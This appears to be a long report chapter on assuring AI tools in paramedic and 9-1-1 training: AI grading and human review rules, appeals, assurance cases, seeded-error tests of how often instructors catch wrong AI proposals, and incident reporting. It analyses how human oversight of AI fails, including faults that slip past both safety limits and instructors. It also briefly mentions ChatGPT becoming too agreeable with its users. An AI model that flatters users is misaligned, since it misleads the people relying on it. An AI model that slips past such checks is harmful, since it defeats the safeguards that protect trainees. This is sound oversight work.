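The University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center has used AI to score over 3,200 students in three academic years, in both practice and graded assessments, according to UT-REAL's *UTSW Pilot Surpasses 7,000 AI-Graded Encounters*. The project reports a kappa of 0.830 between its AI and expert raters, compared with 0.732 between human raters. Faculty make the final decision, and UT-REAL's *About the Project* states that they must review the roughly 20% of results in which the AI is least confident. People also review weaker performances, according to UT-REAL's *Reimagining OSCE Grading and Medical Education at UT Southwestern*.

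Other programmes could choose a different rule, and each lets some errors through.

| A person confirms | Main benefit | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | Can correct wrong passes and wrong fails | Mistakes the examiner shares with the AI, or approves without looking |
| Failures only | Protects competent trainees | Every wrong pass |
| Borderline results | Puts effort where small errors change the verdict | Large errors far from the pass mark |
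| Low-confidence results | Finds errors cheaply | Errors the AI is sure about |
| A random sample | Estimates how often the AI is wrong | Most individual errors |

*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) has a person review only the answers that the AI scores below a threshold, because earlier studies found that AI graders reject correct work more often than they accept wrong work. That makes sense in calculus, but for an emergency service, wrongly passing a trainee is worse than wrongly failing one. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, though strict on compression depth, accepted 89% of incorrect hand positions. Reviewing only failures would not catch such errors. It can only turn fails into passes, so if the reviewers are as lenient as those instructors, they will overturn some correct fails.

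**Borderline results.** The range of scores reviewed around the pass mark should match the size of the AI's errors. Given the differences Gao and colleagues found, a pass mark of 90 would require review of every AI score from about 82.5 to 95. That range includes at least half of their class, so the rule would save little work. A pass mark of 60 would require no reviews, because the AI's lowest score was 77.

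Filtering AI scores by confidence misses some errors. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), accepting every high-confidence score that the AI hadn't flagged would have cleared 1,724 of 1,898 question parts, but 87 of these (5%) were more than one point away from the official score. Scoring the same work several times doesn't solve this either, because an AI can misread handwriting the same way each time and repeat the wrong score (*What a difference two years make*, 2026). Likewise, if speech recognition drops a trainee's question about the address, every rescoring of that transcript will miss it.

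Random samples work well for monitoring the software but do little to protect individuals. If 2% of passes are wrong, a check of 50 passes has a 36% chance of finding no errors.

For the final decision, a person should judge every result before seeing the AI's score. This takes relatively little time because trainees take far fewer exam calls than practice calls. If each of 12 trainees takes three exam calls and each review lasts 11.5 minutes, reviewing the whole class takes just under seven hours. By comparison, preparing one new call-taker can take up to 720 hours of instruction. The AI's score then serves as a second mark, and another examiner settles any disagreement that affects the verdict or a life-saving step.

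For grades that only contribute to a later decision, a programme could combine the rules that take less reviewer time. People would review failures, borderline and low-confidence results, any missed life-saving step, and a random sample of clear passes. The sample matters most if the AI turns out to score trainees too highly.

*AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, a review of AI-played patients, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that they are most ready to be used for practising history-taking and communication, and describes them as "not autonomous assessors". The committee that makes the final decision should see the AI's scores alongside supervisors' reports and other exam results, with a note of which of the AI's scores a person has checked.

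### Disputed scores and appeals

One Nashville trainee reported a system error, saying she had verified an address but received no credit. The recording showed that she asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without checking the spelling or the cross-streets. Quality-assurance staff compare such reports with recordings and logs before developers change anything. They found that 28.24% of reported errors were trainee mistakes.

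The researchers use this figure to warn against changing the software whenever someone complains, and they are right that doing so could have weakened good rules. But nearly 72% of the reports were not shown to be the trainee's mistake. Some of those may have been about lost connections or poor sound rather than scores, and *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* doesn't break them down or give the total number of reports. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the software scores wrongly, but it does show that an examinations office should not start by assuming that a trainee who complains is making excuses.

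The researchers attribute the mistaken reports to stress, partly because trainees at every level of experience made them. They didn't measure stress, and the trainee in their example may have thought that asking for an address counted as verifying it. Clearer instructions would fix that misunderstanding. Trainees also blamed the software more often on complex calls, by 2.6 percentage points for each unit on the researchers' complexity scale. A centre that puts difficult calls in its exam should expect more appeals and set aside staff time to handle them.

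When a trainee disputes a score from a practice session, a quick answer from quality-assurance staff is enough, because a trainee who remains unconvinced has lost little. An exam appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision and doesn't work for the vendor. That person should mark the recording without seeing either earlier score, and only then look at the AI's answers and the text of the rule.

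Trainees shouldn't have to work out what went wrong. Gao and colleagues point out in their study of MedEasy, the AI patient system, that a learner who sees something odd may have to guess whether the cause is the case, how the software interpreted a question, the interface or her own reasoning. An appeal form can be limited to which score she disputes and what she remembers doing. In the bus exercise, B knew that the casualty had still been breathing but couldn't have known that the software had started the clock too early.

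Appeals also correct only wrongful fails, because nobody appeals against a pass. If an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the centre should rescore everyone the rule affected. Rescoring may show that someone who passed should have failed, and the centre should decide before the first exam how it will handle such cases. Withdrawing a certificate months later is harsh when the centre made the mistake. A prompt retest, with supervised work in the meantime, is usually fairer and still protects callers.

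## Building and judging the assurance case

A centre that approves its scenarios, trains its instructors, keeps good logs and hears appeals may still be unable to explain to an accreditor how it knows these measures keep people safe. An assurance case provides that explanation through a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In the usual structure, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes, evidence such as test results supports small claims, which together support one top-level claim.

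For the stop control in the bus exercise, the claim is that anyone can halt the exercise within three seconds, and the evidence is 20 successful drills. The argument has to show why results from a quiet hall should also hold in one with a siren and four shouting actors. The stated limits are the conditions nobody tested, such as calling a stop while the wireless network was down. A folder with a vendor's certificate, a pilot report and a satisfaction survey contains no argument, so a reviewer can't tell which claim each document is meant to support.

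### A case for the bus exercise

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that the top claim specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority and how much risk is acceptable. A claim such as "The AI trainer is safe" leaves out all of these details.

Suppose the centre has fixed the fault that let a repeated sensor reading through. Its top claim might be that scenario version 3.3, with stress model 1.9 and safety limits version 6, is acceptably safe until 30 June. The claim covers formative practice by second-year paramedic students in groups of four, with one instructor approving the AI's proposals and a colleague watching for distress. The definition of "acceptably safe" must include a numerical limit, which here is no more than five harmful AI changes reaching trainees in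 a year of 200 sessions. The limit is above zero because no affordable test could support a claim of zero.

Each of the three routes to harm then needs its own claim and evidence.

| Route to harm | Claim | Main evidence | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee harmed in the session | At most five harmful AI changes a year reach trainees, and anyone can stop the exercise | Tests of the safety limits, seeded-error test, stop drills | Tested with one instructor and four trainees |
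| Patient harmed by a wrong lesson | Trainees later triage about as well as those who practised on a fixed script | Expert review; a comparison one month later, without AI | Staged casualties only |
| Wrong verdict on a trainee | Nothing the AI produces reaches anyone who decides who passes | Attempts to open the reports from examiners' accounts | Lapses if the centre uses the reports for grading |

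The three rows need different arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the parts of AI safety cases, including arguments that a system is no worse than a baseline and arguments that containment keeps it safe. Containment works well for wrong verdicts because, if examiners cannot open the AI's reports, the centre doesn't have to prove that the reports are accurate enough to justify failing someone.

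The claim about wrong lessons is the hardest to support. Suppose trainees who practise on the fixed script sort 80% of casualties correctly, and the centre wants to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points with AI. By a standard calculation, the centre needs about 198 triage decisions per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that drop if the two methods are equally good. At 12 casualties each, that is 17 trainees per group. But one trainee's decisions tend to be right or wrong together, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 raises the number to 35 per group. Few centres train 70 paramedics a year, so several would have to pool their results, and until they do, the accurate entry in this row is "expert opinion only".

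Realism also matters for this row. Pretolesi and colleagues point out that firefighters have to recognise hazards from smoke density and flame patterns, so poor graphics could make an assessment invalid. An assurance case for firefighting training would therefore need evidence that the virtual smoke looks realistic. A bus-crash exercise with manikins depends less on graphics.

Whether the centre may lawfully estimate trainees' stress still needs a separate answer, because a safe exercise can be illegal.

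### Testing oversight like any other part

A reviewer needs to know how many wrong changes the instructor stops, but the claim "a trained instructor approves every change" describes only staffing. Pretolesi and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which human supervision improved reliability over full automation, but these general findings don't establish how reliable a particular dashboard and its users are.

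The claim should be one that a test can disprove, such as "our instructors reject at least 90% of wrong AI suggestions". A seeded-error test checks this by deliberately giving instructors wrong suggestions and counting how many they reject. If their true rate were only 90%, the chance of rejecting all *n* independent wrong suggestions would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29, where it is 4.7%. Rejecting all 29 therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence.

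A perfect score is a harsh requirement, and a longer test can allow some misses.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if instructors really catch 95% | If they really catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |

All three tests give the same confidence in the 90% claim, but the shortest one fails most teams that deserve to pass. The centre must choose its test before testing begins. If it tests a team on 29 errors, sees one miss, and then adds 17 more errors to qualify under the second row, the chance of wrongly passing a team that catches exactly 90% of errors rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

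The only published result for this kind of supervision is 8 rejections in 17. The top of its 95% interval is about 72%, which refutes the 90% claim for those trainers and that interface. If the trainers' true rate had been 90%, a result that low would occur about once in 87,000 experiments. Another centre may do better with a better dashboard, but it has to provide evidence that it does.

The arithmetic assumes independent trials, but trials with the same instructor are not independent because instructors differ. Suppose five instructors each face six errors and catch all 30. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors per instructor and ρ measures how alike one instructor's responses are. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2, and the 30 trials carry roughly as much information as 15 independent ones. A perfect score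 would then support a catch rate of only 82%. Testing more instructors and giving each one fewer errors to catch is better.

Several choices in the design decide whether the result means anything:

- The test must include good suggestions, because an instructor who rejects everything would get full marks.
- Errors should be of several kinds, such as a loose sensor, an estimate for the wrong trainee and an event that makes no medical sense. A test with 29 loose sensors supports a claim about loose sensors.
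- Errors should be rare enough that nobody is waiting for one. At one in ten proposals, and ten proposals per session, the short test takes 29 sessions, or about seven weeks at 200 sessions a year.
- The software must cancel a seeded event even when the instructor accepts it, so that no trainee pays for the test. Actors playing overwhelmed trainees are a good alternative.
- Instructors should agree in advance to be tested at some point during the term, without knowing when.

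The centre also has to decide how to count proposals that expire unanswered. Expiry protects the trainee, but the instructor may have been looking elsewhere and caught nothing, so expired proposals should be counted separately.

A centre that fails the test can improve the screen or the training and then run a new test, or it can keep the lower figure and rely more on the safety limits. It should not keep repeating the test until it passes by chance.

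### How much the safety limits contribute

We can illustrate the benefit of that second option with invented rates. The centre runs 200 sessions a year with ten AI proposals in each, and 60 of the 2,000 proposals (3%) would harm a trainee. The safety limits block 80% of the harmful proposals before they reach the tablet. If *N* is the number of harmful proposals, *b* the share that the limits block and *r* the share of the rest that instructors reject, then *N*(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) harmful proposals reach trainees.

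| Share instructors reject | Harmful changes a year without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| 8 in 17 | 31.8 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 6 | 1.2 |

With limits, instructors like those in the experiment let through about as many harmful changes as excellent instructors do without limits, which is still more than the five the top claim allows. The centre could meet the claim by improving either layer, but the limits are usually easier to improve. They are ordinary program code, so a technician can test them on hundreds of known bad proposals in an afternoon. If they block all of 299 independent examples, that supports a blocking rate of at least 99% for proposals of that kind.

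However, multiplying the two rates is correct only if they are independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections. The repeated sensor reading in minute nine was such a fault, because it got past both the limits check and the instructor.

Suppose 15 of the 60 harmful proposals come from repeated readings, and neither the limits nor the instructors catch those. The limits block 80% of the other 45, leaving nine, and the instructors reject 90% of those, letting about one through. About 16 harmful changes a year then reach trainees, compared with 1.2 in the table. Nearly all of them come from repeated readings. More instructor training would barely reduce that number, but checking whether the sensor has contact might prevent most of them.

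Limits tend to block the obvious errors, so the errors that reach the instructor may be harder to spot. The seeded errors should therefore be ones that get past the limits.

### Evidence from suppliers

Much of the evidence must come from the vendor, because a centre can't inspect a stress model's training data or a patient simulator's code. Little in the literature helps centres judge what vendors provide. Dasa, Board and colleagues write in *Evaluating AI-driven characters in extended reality (XR) healthcare simulations* that quality assurance for such characters is poorly understood.

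*A Safety Verification Framework for AI-Driven XR Clinical Simulators* (Dasa, Board and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, is a good model of what to ask for. It divided a training simulator for treating severe allergic reactions into eight groups of components and tested each separately. The version built on the Unity game engine passed 80.0% of 280 automated checks, and five of the eight groups passed all of theirs. Most of the problems were in the debriefing, which scored 68.8% for covering the required content. A buyer who sees these separate results can decide to let the simulator run the case and have a person lead the debriefing, which the overall score alone wouldn't justify.

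The researchers also tried to provoke unsafe behaviour in 240 cases, and the simulator handled 84.6% of them correctly. Its main structural weakness was in handling commands that combined a safe instruction with an unsafe one. Trainees under pressure probably give such commands quite often (for example, "give the adrenaline and sit him up").

Dasa and colleagues describe the results on a second game engine, Unreal, as broadly comparable, with 92.1% of checks passed. But the 12-percentage-point gap between Unreal and Unity seems too large for a buyer to ignore, and a centre that installs the Unity version shouldn't accept the Unreal figures as evidence. The study uses "safety" to mean that the simulator keeps its own state consistent, and the researchers say explicitly that it does not mean patient safety. Their checks could support a claim that the virtual patient responds as designed, but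 not a claim that trainees learn the right treatment.

A supplier's file should list the failed tests and the version tested, and describe the people the product was tested on. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* notes that medical AI may perform much worse outside the setting where it was developed. A stress model developed on seated students may well have this problem when used with paramedics who are lifting casualties.

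### Independent testing bodies

Outside testing would be more convincing than a vendor's own, but little is available to buy yet. The MGH Institute of Health Professions runs an AI Assurance Lab for AI used in simulation and teaching. According to its *About Our Lab* page, the lab examines whether an application does what it should, and a sister lab repeats published simulation and AI studies to check their findings. The lab invites developers to collaborate, but the page gives no test results, error rates or pass criteria.

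MGH Institute's *Recent Publications* includes research on debriefing and an evaluation of reasoning models on medical questions from a general benchmark. The evaluation is useful background for choosing a model, but it doesn't test whether an instructor would notice a simulated patient behaving incorrectly. A vendor who mentions working with the lab should therefore produce the report, and the buyer should ask who paid for it and whether the lab was free to publish a bad result.

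UMass Chan Medical School's AI assurance lab brings in experts from UMass Lowell and the research organisation MITRE. *AI Assurance Lab Overview* lists the lab's services as model evaluation, risk assessment and help with regulation. The school's *Our Team* page describes a 24,000-square-foot simulation centre where people try out clinical AI before hospitals use it on patients. The lab mainly tests AI for patient care, but training software needs the same kind of test, with real users in a realistic setting.

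Two training centres could do something similar without a laboratory by writing the seeded errors for each other's instructors, so that neither centre writes the test for its own.

### Who signs, and what reopens the case

Each specialist should sign the part she can judge, as with scenario approval. One named person then signs the whole case and accepts the remaining risk. That person needs the authority to suspend the system, and should not be the vendor or the enthusiast who brought it in. Before that person signs, someone else should spend a few hours trying to prove the case wrong.

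*LLMs as Judges* explores using language models to review assurance cases automatically. A model could plausibly find a claim with no evidence attached, but its review can't confirm that the 20 stop drills took place. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first will face the sign-off problem again.

A signed case covers the system as it was on the day of signing. The centre has to list in advance which changes should reopen part of the case and which should reopen all of it, because once an update is made, someone can always argue that it is minor.

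| What changes | What stops meanwhile | What the centre repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor replaces the stress model | Stress-based proposals | Sensor checks, limits tests and the seeded-error test |
| Employed paramedics replace students | Use with the new group | Legal review, trial run, and the comparison of what trainees learn |
| New instructors join | Their solo supervision | Seeded-error test for them |
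| Reports begin to count towards grades | That use | The entire case |
| A harmful change reaches a trainee | AI changes in that scenario | Whatever the investigation implicates |
| Someone corrects a typing error in the briefing | Nothing | A note in the record |

The model's explanations count as part of the system. A new version might propose the same sirens with more persuasive reasons, and instructors could then catch a smaller share of its bad proposals even though its stress estimates had improved.

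Vendors don't always announce updates, so the contract should require notice and, where possible, let the centre stay on a fixed version while it tests the next. Some changes will still go unannounced. Maria Bajwa, who leads the MGH Institute's lab, told McEvoy, an interviewer for the institute, that educators should check an AI tool after every big update and otherwise every three to six months. She cited the period when ChatGPT became too agreeable with its users. A simulated patient could change in the same way even if the centre altered nothing.

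### Reporting incidents

The most informative incidents may be those in which nobody was hurt. B opened the casualty's airway in good time, so a system that records only injuries would miss what happened in minute nine. The centre should ask staff and trainees to report any AI change that shouldn't have happened, any proposal that breached the safety limits, any wrong score that someone relied on and any failed stop. One form with five fields is enough, provided that a report doesn't count against the instructor who accepted the mistake.

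Someone then has to search the logs for other cases. A repeated reading that went unnoticed once may also appear in 30 earlier sessions, and some of those trainees may have learned the wrong lesson. The vendor also needs to know, because every customer with that version has the same fault. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, and deployers to tell the provider immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a scorer that wrongly fails trainees from one ethnic group could qualify even if nobody is injured.

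A lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety. Even if staff reported every incident, the true rate after 200 sessions without a report could still be as high as 1.5% of sessions (the upper 95% confidence limit).

### When training material reaches patients

A case that didn't involve AI shows the danger of mixing training with real work. In December 2014, an urgent care clinic in New York gave two patients non-sterile intravenous saline made for practising on manikins. Both survived, but they developed fevers during the infusion and went to hospital, one with sepsis and a dangerous clotting disorder.

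Robyn, Hunter and colleagues traced the simulation saline for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients*. Between May 2014 and the recall in January 2015, 43 clinical facilities in 23 states had bought it, and none had known it was for simulation. Ten facilities might have given it to 45 patients. By 9 February 2015, investigators had reports of adverse events in 25 people, 11 of whom had been in hospital. Two patients had died, but it is unknown whether the saline contributed.

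The clinics had ordered the bags through their normal distributors. Two of the New York facilities had received an alert that their usual saline was unavailable and that they should pick an alternative. The bag looked like real saline, its label read "PRACTI-0.9% Sodium Chloride", and the words about clinical simulation were less than two millimetres high. Nothing on it warned against use in patients. Robyn and colleagues cite earlier safety notices about training products, including one about a practice EpiPen that someone used during a resuscitation.

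AI training tools produce material that could go astray in the same way. Nashville's AI callers use ordinary telephones and give real local addresses, so a practice call that reached a live console would sound like a real emergency. An AI-written treatment protocol with a planted error could reach an ambulance crew if it were saved in the wrong folder.

The saline case suggests where to put barriers between training and live work. A label helps only if someone who isn't expecting training material will notice it, so "exercise" should appear on every page and screen, and at the start of every practice call. Physical and technical separation is stronger than labelling. Practice phones should have no route to the live queue, and training accounts should have no access to real patient records. Someone should test this by trying to get a practice call through, after warning the live supervisor.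 A vendor should also be able to quickly list every centre that uses a faulty version. In the saline case, four New York facilities learned from the health department's search of order records that they had the product, before they had given it to anyone.

Approval for use in training also must not count as approval for live use. A vendor may offer the same model as a live aid for call-takers, but the assurance case for training does not support that use.

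### What general standards would add

The closest existing model for such a case is a pair of English clinical-safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician responsible for the process. Under NHS guidance, the manufacturer documents the risks, the controls it has built in and any controls it is passing on to the deploying organisation. The deploying organisation then puts the controls passed to it into practice and looks for local risks.

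Most training software falls outside both standards. Under NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*, the standards apply to products that influence patients' direct care in real time or near real time. A practice tool that is also used as a live aid would probably be covered. NHS Digital still strongly recommends the standards for products that fall outside their scope.

The standards are also under revision. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions do not adequately address AI. For now, health bodies must "have regard to" them, but recent legislation allows future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the consultation.

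Two general AI standards cover more organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and recommends that organisations define, assess and document human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance.

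| Standard | What it would add for training software | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A named safety officer, a hazard log and a formal handover of risks from vendor to centre | Harm to trainees and wrong verdicts, since the focus is patients |
| NIST framework | Questions about measuring oversight, switching a system off and communicating incidents | Pass marks; nobody certifies the answers |
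| ISO/IEC 42001 | Audits, supplier controls, impact assessments and a duty to correct failures | Whether a particular product or instructor performs well |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers management, so a vendor could hold one while the instructors using its product miss half of all wrong suggestions. The English model is the best starting point for a small centre. A named clinical safety officer and a hazard log cost little, and thousands of people in England have trained for the role, so a centre attached to an NHS hospital may find an officer there. The officer can use the NIST framework as a source of questions. ISO certification makes more sense for vendors and large health systems.

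### A reviewer's checklist

- Does the top claim name the versions, trainees, use, staffing and end date? Compare them with what is running in the hall today.
- Did the centre set its acceptable level of risk before it saw the results?
- Does each route to harm have its own evidence? A satisfaction survey doesn't count for any of them.
- How many seeded errors did instructors face, of what kinds, and how many good suggestions did they reject? Ask for the test plan and its date.
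- Did the people who took the test include those who will supervise next week?
- How many harmful changes would reach trainees if the instructor accepted every proposal?
- Which single fault could get past both the safety limits and the instructor?
- Do the supplier's results concern this version, and do they include the failures?
- What happens when someone tries to open an AI report from an examiner's account, or to send a practice call to a live console? Ask to watch.
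- Who can suspend the system, and could that person be reached on a Saturday?
- What did the last model update trigger? If the answer is "nothing", look up the date of the last update in the logs.
- Pick one reported near miss and follow it to a change in the software, the limits or the training. If there are no near misses, ask three instructors privately when they last rejected a proposal, and why.
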